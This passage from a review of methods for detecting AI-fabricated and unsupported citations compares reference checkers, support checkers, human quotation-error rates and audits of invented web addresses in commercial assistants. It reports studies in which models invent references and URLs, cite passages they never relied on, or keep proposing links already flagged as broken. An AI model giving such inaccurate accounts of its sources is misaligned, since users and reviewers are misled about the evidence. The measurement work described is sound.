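CiteAudit's results depend heavily on the model it uses and have changed between versions of the paper. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes an earlier version, in which the pipeline caught all 467 bad references and raised 100 false alarms. The revised paper reports 444 bad references caught and 149 false alarms. The earlier version used a different model, which may account for the change.

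Most of the 467 bad references pointed to real works but got details wrong. Tong and colleagues tried to trace 423 of them and identified the intended work for 252. In 185 of those, only the authors were wrong. They found no unique real source for the other 171. These recall figures therefore mainly measure how well the checkers detect errors in references to real works.

Shi and colleagues also built an artificial test set, with 3,586 good references taken from bibliographic databases and 2,500 altered ones. They argue that it resembles real bibliographies because GPTZero caught 72.4% of the bad references in both. But the rates of false alarms on good references differed considerably. GPTZero's rate was 17% on the clean database entries and 47% on references from manuscripts. GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 48%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 94% to 26%. Tests that start from clean records,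 as Khajavi's also did, may be a poor guide to how many false alarms a printed bibliography will raise.

There is less evidence on checkers for legal citations. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), two master's students built a tool that extracts the case citations from a court filing and checks whether each case exists and supports the text. They ran it on 26 public filings that contained false citations, and it takes about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no recall or false-alarm rate, but the team released its test data, so others can measure them.

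### Checking without a lookup pipeline

The simplest alternative is to ask a chatbot whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit. Average accuracy was 38%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

Models that merely lacked the relevant knowledge should have scored about 50%, so something else probably lowered the results. Replies in the wrong format may have counted as errors, though this isn't stated in the paper. Xu and colleagues had turned on web search through an outside service, which they acknowledge may not have activated the models' full search tools. Similarly, Shi and colleagues observed that chatbots didn't reliably search even when told to.

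Khajavi and colleagues asked models to sort references into correct, slightly wrong and fabricated, and found that web search made the models much more accurate. GPT 5.4's accuracy rose from 64.8% to 73.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.1% to 81.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 55.6% to 78.7%. CiteCheck reached 88.9%. Newer models still need to look references up. When Tong and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to judge CiteAudit's references without retrieval, it caught only 120 of the 467 bad ones.

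Agreement between models, which worked well as a filter in Naser's audit, requires no database. But asking three models takes at least three times as many queries, and the filter works better for a list that models are still generating than for one an author has already written. The titles that two models both produced usually made up 15% to 25% of their combined list, but the figure was 54% for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

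Naser's classifier uses even less information, since its only input is the text of the reference. Its AUC, a ranking score where guessing gives 0.5, was 0.876 on models represented in its training data and averaged 0.834 on new ones. It classified 79.1% of references correctly, but labelling every reference real would have been right 58% of the time.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, notes that the classifier's labels come from Naser's own matching procedure, so the classifier may partly have learned which references databases match easily. Naser suggests using it as a first filter, which could cut database lookups by an estimated 40% to 60%. This seems reasonable for a chatbot's output but is riskier for a manuscript, because any bad reference the classifier lets through would never be looked up, and nobody has tested the classifier on references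 that people wrote.

### Why good references raise alarms

A failed search often means the database has no record of the work. Abbonato notes that Crossref covers works with a registered DOI well, but may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. Semantic Scholar is strongest in computer science and biomedicine. OpenAlex covers the most, but its records vary in quality. Many books have no DOI, or exist in several editions with different years and publishers. Government reports, software manuals and web pages may not be in any scholarly database, which is why Xu's flagged references included 490 to such sources.

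CiteAnchor tries to avoid these errors by first classifying each reference as a paper, book or web resource. It then searches different services, including Google Books, and applies different rules for each type. For example, if the database record has no publisher, CiteAnchor treats the publisher in the reference as unconfirmed rather than wrong. It also allows a preprint and its published version to differ in year and venue. Without this adaptation to source types, its F1 with GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 8.0 points. However, the test provides little evidence about books, since only 4 of the 423 bad references that Tong and colleagues analyzed were books.

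Checkers can fail to match real works in languages other than English, even when the database includes them. An author may cite a German article by an English translation of its title, while the database has only the German title. The edit distance between the two is large, so the reference fails the check. Names from Russian, Arabic or Chinese have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so author matching can fail as well. The references in these tests came largely from computer science, physics and other sciences, and Naser warns that results may differ in law, the humanities and scholarship in other languages. False alarms are probably more common for history references than they were in these tests.

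Other false alarms come from technical problems rather than from the work cited. Formatting commands copied along with a reference can spoil the search. Semantic Scholar limits how many requests it answers, and when it returns nothing, the checker that Neralla and colleagues tested gives the reference a score of zero. That checker also uses a language model to split references into fields, and the model doesn't always split them the same way, so the same reference can pass one day and fail the next.

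### When bad references are rare

Suppose that 300 of 100,000 references are fabricated. Badalova and Mayr quote an audit with estimates close to this rate for 2025 papers in PubMed Central and on the preprint server arXiv. A checker with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 285 of the 300, but it would also flag 997 of the 99,700 good references. Precision would be 285 ÷ (285 + 997), or 22%, so nearly four out of five flags would be wrong.

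The tools tested so far would do worse than this if their measured rates carried over:

| Checker | Caught, of 300 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 285 | 997 | 22% |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 243 | 1,864 | 12% |
| CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash | 285 | 5,142 | 5% |
| RefChecker | 291 | 50,552 | 0.6% |

For nine out of ten flags to be right, a checker with 95% recall could raise only about 32 false alarms, or one for every 3,100 good references. None of the tools compared above came close to that rate.

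The example checker is much more precise on raw chatbot output. If half of 100,000 references are fabricated, it catches 47,500 and raises 500 false alarms, for a precision of 99%. It therefore makes sense to check a model's references before they go into a manuscript, where they would be mixed with hundreds that the author found and read.

For published work, a person has to check the references that the software flags. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a pilot study on assessing computing dissertations, recommends manual review of any reference that fails a check, not automatic rejection. The machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS also sent flagged references to human reviewers in 2026. A reviewer can try things that the software didn't. Xu and colleagues, for example, looked through the table of contents of a conference volume to confirm that one cited paper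 did not exist.

Reviewing the 1,282 flags in the example would take about two weeks at the pace of Xu's sixteen reviewers, who checked each flag at least twice. A second automated checker would remove some false alarms, but fewer than one might hope, because CheckIfExist, Hallucinator, HalRef and RefChecker all search Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A book missing from all three databases will fail all four checks.

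### What gets past a checker

A fabricated title can be too close to a real one for a title check to catch. Suppose a model cited a nonexistent paper, "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", and a real paper was called "Adaptive watermarking for source code detection". The titles would differ by three edits in 48 characters, giving a similarity of 0.94, so CiteVerifier would accept the fabricated reference. A higher threshold would catch it, but would also flag more real titles with typing errors. Comparing authors would help more, unless the fabricated reference also listed the real paper's authors. In two of the six misses that Neralla and colleagues examined, most or all of the cited authors matched those on the real paper with that title.

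A checker can also reuse an old verdict when it shouldn't. CiteAudit stores the references it has verified and uses embeddings to compare each new one with them. If the similarity is above 0.92, the new reference passes without a search. This saves time on works that many papers cite, but a familiar reference with one invented co-author could easily exceed that threshold.

Sometimes the database contains the invented work. Xu and colleagues found a 2024 security paper that cites "Detail enhancement analysis based hardware Trojan detection using thermal maps", supposedly a 2018 article. Google Scholar lists it only as a citation record, meaning that other papers cite it. The volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and the article isn't in the journal's archives. Xu and colleagues suspect that it is an internal or restricted document, so the reference may not have come from a model.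 They counted it as untraceable, but a checker that treats any Google Scholar entry as proof that a work exists would pass it.

A fabricated reference could get into databases the same way, and each author who copies it makes it look more credible. The AugMix reference with the wrong title has 220 citations in Google Scholar. Checking several databases protects against this only if they collect their records independently, but OpenAlex takes some of its data from Crossref.

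A real identifier can make a fabricated reference look genuine. A tool that tests only whether the DOI works would have passed 21 of the 33 fabricated references with DOIs in Linardon's study. CiteCheck's first model sometimes relied on a matching identifier even though the title was different, so Khajavi and colleagues added a second model to review such cases. Without it, macro-F1 fell from 88.7 to 84.7.

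Automatic correction can replace a fabricated reference with a real paper that the author may never have read. CheckIfExist lets users export corrected records and paste them into their manuscripts, which is useful when the intended paper is clear, as with the AugMix title. If the cited work never existed, the nearest match is just a real paper with a similar title. This error is harder to notice than the original fabrication, because the new reference will pass every later database check whether or not the paper supports the sentence that cites it. Tong and colleagues designed CiteAnchor to propose a replacement only when the evidence points to a single work. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it flagged the reference and then either found the right source or correctly proposed none in 74.7% of the 423 cases, compared with 58.4% for the same model with ordinary web search.

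## Tests of whether a real source supports the claim

A database lookup can confirm that a cited work exists and that the reference's details are correct, but someone has to read the work to learn whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Support checkers automate this reading, but software does it far less reliably than it matches titles.

### Why support is harder to check

A checker may have only a paper's abstract, because the full text often isn't public. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge whether human scientists' claims matched the papers they cited. It accepted 17% of the correct citations when given the abstracts and 36% when given the full texts, or 38% when the prompt also included examples. Its only mistakes were rejecting correct citations. Choi and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the model's lack of specialist knowledge, and note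 that small differences in terminology could make a model reject a good citation.

A claim also has several parts, and one wrong part can make the whole claim wrong. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim, linked to a calculus textbook, that a Taylor series approximates a function by adding up finitely many terms. The topic and most of the wording are right, but the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum. Comparing the words in the claim and the source doesn't expose this kind of error. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that passages refuting a claim shared almost as many words with it as passages supporting it.

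Support also comes in degrees, whereas a work either exists or doesn't.

### One claim, step by step

*SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes a checker that takes a sentence and the paper it cites, and returns one of four verdicts: supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. In an invented example, the checker might receive the sentence "Lee et al. (2021) showed that daily walking reduces the risk of heart disease by 30% in older adults", together with the paper by Lee et al.

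1. A language model removes the attribution, which leaves "Daily walking reduces the risk of heart disease by 30% in older adults".
2. Software extracts the paper's text and cuts it into overlapping chunks of 512 characters, or about 80 words.
3. It selects the 15 chunks whose embeddings are closest to the claim and the 15 that match its words best.
4. Another model ranks these chunks and keeps the top three.
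5. A language model compares the three chunks with the claim and returns a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation.

Suppose the best chunk reads "Among women aged 65 to 79, those who walked daily had a 30% lower incidence of heart disease than those who did not". The number matches the claim, but the population doesn't quite match, because the study covered only women aged 65 to 79. The claim's verb "reduces" also implies causation, which the study doesn't establish, since it compared women who chose to walk with women who didn't, and healthier women may walk more. The right verdict is "partially supported", and the writer can fix the sentence by narrowing the population and dropping the causal verb.

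The three chunks add up to roughly 250 words. If Lee's discussion section reported that the difference vanished after adjustment for smoking, and the chunk containing that finding ranked fourth, it would not reach the checker. The system also checks each source separately. If the sentence cited one study of women and another of men, the system might label each citation partial even though the two studies together covered the whole population.

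The verdicts are hard to tell apart. Haan illustrates "partially supported" with a claim that exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in heart disease, "unsupported" with a claim that coffee cures cancer, and "uncertain" with a claim that vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis. In all three examples, the claim exaggerates a weaker or more variable effect reported in the source, so two careful people could easily sort them differently.

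### Classifiers and language models

An entailment classifier is one type of support checker. One text entails another if a person who accepted the first would conclude that the second is true. Researchers train a fairly small model on pairs of texts labeled "entails", "contradicts" or "neither". They then give it the source as the first text and the claim as the second, and it returns a probability that the source entails the claim. Researchers can instead give a general language model the claim, the source and written instructions, and ask for a verdict with reasons. This is usually slower and more expensive, but the instructions can cover problems such as exaggeration.

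*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) tested two ways to check whether a source supports a claim: prompting large models and training smaller ones. GPT-4 did best on answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, with about 85% accuracy. However, Bing ran on GPT-4, so the model was partly evaluating its own output.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets with human labels, balanced so that half of the claims are supported. On the three datasets kept out of training, GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 78.9 when it reasoned before answering, and an 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier scored 80.5. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 84.2 after further training on the benchmark's other datasets. But on claims from questions by domain experts, no model scored above 62, with or without that training.

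Li and colleagues also examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two thirds, the model had missed a detail or failed to make an inference that people make easily. Another 27% arose because the human labellers had seen the whole web page while the model saw only an excerpt, so its judgments may have been reasonable for the text it was given.

### Strict and lenient checkers

Goo and colleagues tested five checkers on 208 human-labeled pairs of a scientific claim and a passage. The table converts their results into the terms used for reference checkers, so recall is the share of unsupported claims that a checker flagged.

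| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a 3-billion-parameter model trained for the task | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own citation check | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for testing retrieval systems | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment classifier | 97% | 75% |

These differences mostly reflect the different thresholds the checkers use to judge a citation. Three of the five also give a continuous score, and those three raised similar numbers of false alarms when Goo and colleagues compared them at the same recall. GPT-4o separated good citations from bad ones no better than the small model did.

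The choice of checker therefore has a large effect on published results. Goo and colleagues ran all five checkers on the same answers from research systems and got unsupported rates from about 3% to about 18%. On 300 cited sentences, three checkers largely agreed about which citations were sound, but when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. Goo and colleagues also warn that showing a checker only the beginning of a passage raises the unsupported rate severalfold. This may affect the comparison of 14 research agents described earlier, which cut pages short for at least one of its tests.

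The false-alarm rates in the table can't apply to ordinary citations. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 75% of the supported claims in the test, but flagged at most about 18% of all citations in the systems' answers. The test pairs must have been much harder, so it is hard to predict how any of these checkers would perform on a given manuscript.

One way to set a checker's threshold is to use labelled examples. Given 99 citations that people have identified as unsupported, the software sorts them by the checker's support score, takes the 90th lowest as the threshold, and flags every new citation that scores at or below it. If a new unsupported citation resembles the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs, so the chance of a flag is at least 90%. When Goo and colleagues calibrated a checker this way, it caught 90% of similar cases. But their unsupported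 examples were passages taken from elsewhere in the same paper, which were easy to reject. The same threshold caught only 37% of passages that were closely related to the claim but didn't support it. Recalibrating on harder examples restores the guarantee but gives people more flags to review.

### How much people agree

Human labels are the standard for all of these tests, but people disagree about support too. *GANDR*, a legal system from September 2026, splits answers into claims and gives each one of four verdicts. According to *GANDR* (2026), two annotators independently chose the same verdict for 88.5% of the sampled claims. Researchers often correct such figures for luck with Cohen's kappa:

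kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree on 25% of the claims by chance, 88.5% agreement gives a kappa of (0.885 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.85, which matches the reported value. The checker's verdict matched the annotators' on only 45.8% of the claims, which gives a kappa of about 0.28.

The checker did much better at spotting that something was wrong. It flagged 87.5% of the claims that the annotators thought needed attention, and 80% of its flags were right. An editor could use it to find claims that need attention, but shouldn't rely on it to identify what is wrong with them. These figures somewhat overstate the checker's performance, because they leave out the claims on which the annotators disagreed. The annotators also judged the claims as the checker had split them, so they couldn't notice any that it had dropped.

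In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. Three language models matched one of them on 90% to 95% of a sample and the other on 80% to 90% of a different sample. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second person accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. If people agree less than 90% of the time, a checker's 95% accuracy against one person's labels partly reflects how closely its standards match that person's.

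Disagreements between human and model raters don't all run in the same direction, so no simple correction applies. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language model agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and the model was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two language models rated 100 biomedical outputs, including many difficult ones, and agreement among the four was low. One model rarely agreed with either student.

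People and models have particular trouble telling whether a source contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026) found the lowest agreement on claims its checker had marked as refuted. An author probably needs to delete a contradicted claim, but an unmentioned one may be true and need only a better source.

Some benchmarks report closer agreement. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers Chinese legal reports, gives a kappa of 0.82 between its model and an expert. But some published accuracy figures don't measure agreement with people about whether a source supports a claim. Haan's best models gave the expected verdict for 66% of 112 citations, but GPT-4.1 had supplied the expected verdicts, so the figure measures how well small models match a larger one. Haan also reports a score of 84% that gives credit for near misses. On a set with no "uncertain" cases, a checker that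 called every citation "partially supported" would score at least 67% by that measure.

CiteGuard reads a passage with one citation removed and tries to find the missing paper. Its accuracy is 68.1%, close to the human figure of 69.2%. This is useful for writers, but a system could do it well without being able to tell whether a given citation is sound. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* tested eight models against labels from a council of six models. The six disagreed with each other about factual support for 115 of the 624 pairs.

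### How often human authors get it wrong

People cited sources that didn't support their claims long before chatbots existed. Medical researchers call this a quotation error, even when the author paraphrases. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies in which reviewers had compared about 32,000 cited claims with their sources. It estimates that 16.9% of the claims were wrong in some way and that 8.0% had major errors, in which the source seriously conflicts with the claim or doesn't support it at all. The rate hasn't improved since the 1980s.

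In one major error, a paper stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error is a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count secondary quotations, where an author credits a review article with a finding from someone else's research. Across the seven studies that measured agreement between reviewers, the average kappa was 0.73, so these judgments aren't perfectly consistent.

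An earlier analysis by the same two researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total much higher, estimating that 25.4% of quotations were wrong and 11.9% had major errors. The difference comes mainly from counting errors per reference rather than per claim. A paper cites each reference about 1.56 times on average, so 100 references correspond to about 156 cited claims. If reviewers find 25 errors, the rate is 25% per reference but 16% per claim. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 earlier studies per claim, they got 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, made a similar correction and got 14.5%.

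The correction may go too far. The average error rate was 21.5% where the original studies counted the claims and 12.7% where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the count. Error rates also vary so widely between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

AI research agents have done worse than this in most tests. In the comparison of 14 models, the cited pages failed to support 23% to 61% of the facts in the proprietary models' reports. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because that test's scoring was strict and didn't separate trivial errors from serious ones. The human figures come from published medical articles, most of them peer-reviewed. A fair comparison would have the same reviewers check both kinds of text without knowing which was which.

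### Sources attached afterwards

A citation can be correct even though the model never used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to write that statement. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model already knows an answer and then looks for a document that agrees with it.

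One example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's night life. A model might take the answer from the first document and cite it, or answer from memory and then cite the first document because it agrees. The reader sees the same text either way. A model that answers from memory and then looks only for the word "Berlin" could also cite the night-life document, which doesn't support the answer.

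Wallat and colleagues tested for this kind of word matching in Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. They had it answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone gave no evidence for the answer. The model repeated its earlier statement 63% to 70% of the time, and in those cases they checked whether it now cited the altered passage.

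- If the phrase was in a random passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time.
- If it was in a passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited, the rate was 57%.
- If it was in a passage that the model had cited for something else, the rate was 55%.

Wallat and colleagues describe this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the experiment measured how often the model could be led to cite a planted phrase, not how often its normal citations were unfaithful. The model might have read the answer in the right passage and then added a second, careless citation. A relevant passage about penguins with "Emperor penguin" at the end might also look like real evidence. The fact-replacement experiment in *Cited but Unused*, described earlier, is more direct evidence that models cite passages they haven't relied on.

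If a source supports a sentence, a reader who only wants to confirm that sentence has the evidence, and it hardly matters whether the model took the claim from the source or from memory. It matters more when the source might have disagreed. Suppose a doctor asks for the maximum dose of a drug, and the model answers 40 mg from memory and cites the current label, which gives the same figure. If the manufacturer later lowers the limit to 20 mg, a model that takes its answer from the label will change it, while one that relies on memory may repeat 40 mg and cite the new label. A support checker could catch that mistake, but it couldn't catch a model that retrieved five documents, left out the three that contradicted its memorized answer and cited the other two.

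### What passes every check

Suppose two of five trials of a treatment found a benefit and three found none. An answer that describes only the two successful trials can be accurate in every sentence and pass a checker that compares each sentence with its source. Goo and colleagues leave the problem of judging whether the evidence as a whole justifies the answer to future work. The human error rates don't cover such omissions either, because Baethge and Jergas didn't examine whether authors cited selectively. To detect an omission, a checker would have to search for studies the author left out and decide which of them mattered.

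An answer can also have good citations in the wrong places. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer cites several documents for the fact that *The Choice* is a novel, but none for the duration it gives, "three months". The average score for its citations would still be very high. *GANDR* also notes a related difficulty with claims of absence. If a lawyer writes that no court has ruled on a question, there may be no document to cite.

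A source can support a claim and still be wrong. Goo and colleagues applied their checker to a dataset of questions about whether medical studies reached a positive or negative conclusion, and its agreement with the correct answers was close to chance (a kappa of 0.02). They had expected this, since the checker tests only whether a passage backs a claim. A small, badly designed trial can fully support a sentence that reports its result. *LegalCiteTrust* scores a legal source's applicability separately from whether the source exists and whether the report represents it accurately.

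A real source may also have been retracted. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that …?" ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the paper gives both numbers), so 27 or 28 came with no warning. DeepSeek-V3 used a retracted paper only once, mainly because it fabricated references in 82 of its answers. The questions were written to elicit these papers, so the results don't show how often retracted work turns up in ordinary use. The models tested all date from early 2025 or before.

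A support checker would pass most of those citations, since the retracted papers did reach the conclusions in the questions. But of the failures it misses, citing a retracted paper is probably the easiest to detect automatically. Yao and colleagues found the papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", and a reference checker could run the same search when it looks up each work.

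## Audits of commercial assistants and research tools

Most of the experiments described so far tested pipelines that researchers had built or configured. An audit instead tests a commercial product, such as ChatGPT or a legal database, by asking it questions much as a customer would and checking the answers. The results reflect everything that shapes those answers, including the company's search engine, filters and hidden instructions to the model, so an audit is a better guide to the risk users face.

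Audits of commercial assistants are a poor guide to what causes fabricated references, because auditors usually can't see how the product searches or which pages the model read. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models through the companies' APIs. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. OpenAI's o4-mini searched for 634, but for only 478 after the researchers gave it leaked search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat. A company can therefore change how often its assistant answers from memory by editing instructions that users never see.

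Products also change faster than researchers can publish. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the main audit of commercial legal tools as a snapshot of a few products on one set of questions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of fabricated legal citations did not fall steadily over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

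### Addresses with no sign of ever existing

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether the web addresses that AI products cite lead to a page. A model can name a real article and get only its address wrong, so an invented address isn't quite the same as a fabricated reference, although a reader who clicks the link finds nothing in either case.

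The paper's first set of answers came from DRBench, a benchmark of 100 research questions in Chinese and English with ready-made reports from 23 systems. The paper reports 53,090 web addresses from ten systems, but its counts for those ten add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems. Software requested each page and recorded whether it opened. If it didn't, the software looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.

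| System | Addresses | Did not open | No archived copy | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
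| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Between 5% and 18% of the web addresses didn't open, and between 3% and 13% showed no sign of ever having existed. All ten systems date from 2024 or 2025, and newer products have since replaced most of them.

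In Rao and colleagues' pooled results, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The agents' higher rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their addresses and about nine tenths of the invented ones. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its addresses, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models. Google's agent cited 113 addresses per report and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15, while OpenAI's cited 41 and invented one or two.

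Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, which would be a version of the closed list described earlier, and that Google's may combine parts of several real addresses into a new one. Both explanations are plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm either.

The audit left out 13 of the 23 systems. Three of them appeared to have invented every address, which the researchers took as a sign that they had never searched the web. That is doubtful for at least one, Nvidia's AI-Q, which retrieved pages when Hirsch and colleagues tested it, so a fault in the data seems more likely.

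For the second set of answers, Rao and colleagues put 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields to three models with web search and collected 168,021 web addresses. The share that didn't open was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, the share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and for Claude it reached 17.4% in medicine. Rao and colleagues don't report how many of these addresses were invented, so the range of 3% to 13% applies only to the first ten systems.

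The models may not have cited all of these addresses. The researchers took them from the part of the software's output that lists search results and sources, which can include pages that never appear in the answer. In tests by Amani and colleagues, models cited 11% to 40% of the pages their searches returned. The second set may therefore be a better measure of how out of date the companies' search indexes are than of what their models cite.

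### Telling dead links from invented ones

If a page no longer opens but the archive lookup finds a copy in the Wayback Machine, the page once existed. If the lookup finds no copy, the address was probably never real.

This check can err in both directions. The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so a real page that it never copied will look invented once it goes offline. An invented address can look real because some websites redirect any unknown address to their home page, so the link opens, and the archive sometimes stores such pages too. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but they acknowledge in a footnote that gaps in the archive push the estimates up.

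The study by Amani and colleagues gives some idea of the size of this error. They ran a similar lookup on 159,580 addresses that ChatGPT had cited from its own search results, and 2.0% had no archived copy and no longer existed. Search engines normally list pages they have visited, so most of those addresses probably existed once. The figure was 1.0% among the 8,930 cited addresses that had not come from the search results. If the lookup mislabels 1% to 2% of addresses, false alarms could account for much of the Claude models' 3% but little of the 13.3% from Google's agent.

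Websites that block automated visitors cause another problem. Between 7% and 17% of the addresses in Rao's second set returned a "forbidden" error, many of them from academic publishers. The researchers were right not to count these as dead, because 99.7% of the 383 such pages they tried in a real browser belonged to working sites, though most were behind a paywall or a bot check. They made a bigger assumption about Reddit, which limits automated requests. After spot checks, they counted all 15,273 of GPT-5.1's Reddit addresses as working. If none of them had worked, GPT-5.1's rate would have been 26.7%.

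### Giving models a link checker

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can call to test an address. It returns one of four labels:

- **Live:** the page opens.
- **Dead:** the site reports that the page doesn't exist, but the archive has a copy.
- **Likely hallucinated:** the site reports that the page doesn't exist, and the archive has no copy.
- **Unknown:** anything else, such as a blocked request or a timeout.

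Three models answered 435 of the specialists' questions with this tool available, and could check and replace their links over several rounds. The paper reports that the share of links that did not open fell below 1% for all three models, but its text and results table give different figures for the links that remained.

| Model | Non-opening before | After, according to the text | Dead or likely hallucinated, in the results table | Unknown |
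|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |

The 0.6% given in the text for GPT-5.1 matches its dead links alone and seems to leave out another 1.8% that the tool labelled as likely hallucinated. The claim of "under 1%" is therefore probably wrong for GPT-5.1, though it is correct for Claude and Gemini on either count.

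GPT-5.1's starting figure of 16.0% is also strange, because it is nearly twice the 8.5% from the main audit even though urlhealth uses a narrower definition of a broken link. The number of addresses per question also fell, from 46.4 in the main audit to 11.1 with the tool. If the "before" figure includes every page the search returned and the "after" figure includes only the links in the answer, part of the improvement comes from counting different things. Even so, the fall to 2.4% is too large to dismiss.

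The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the final links. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links from the earlier answers in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share of the unclassified final links were dead, about 1% to 5% of the links in the corrected answers were still broken.

A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the urlhealth tool and received its warnings, but kept proposing the same flagged links for up to 14 rounds. At the end, 7.5% of its links were still broken. A developer could avoid this by having software delete flagged links automatically, though that would also delete any good links flagged by mistake.

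The experiment measured only whether links worked, and nobody tested whether the replacement pages supported the claims. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, cited pages supported the agents' claims less often as the agents searched more, even though nearly all the links worked.

### Search in everyday chats

Benchmark questions are often harder than the ones people ask chatbots. To get closer to ordinary use, Amani and colleagues recruited 613 people who requested their chat histories under European data-protection law and donated them. The histories contain 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

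Invented addresses were rare in these chats. The share of cited addresses with no sign of having existed was 1.9% for ChatGPT, 1.7% for DeepSeek, 1.2% for Claude and 0.3% for Grok. Another 8% to 10% were impossible to classify. These rates are lower than in Rao's audit partly because Amani and colleagues counted an address only if the site reported that the page didn't exist, whereas Rao's main audit also counted timeouts and most other errors. The assistants also took about 95% or more of their citations from their search results, which leaves few opportunities to invent an address.

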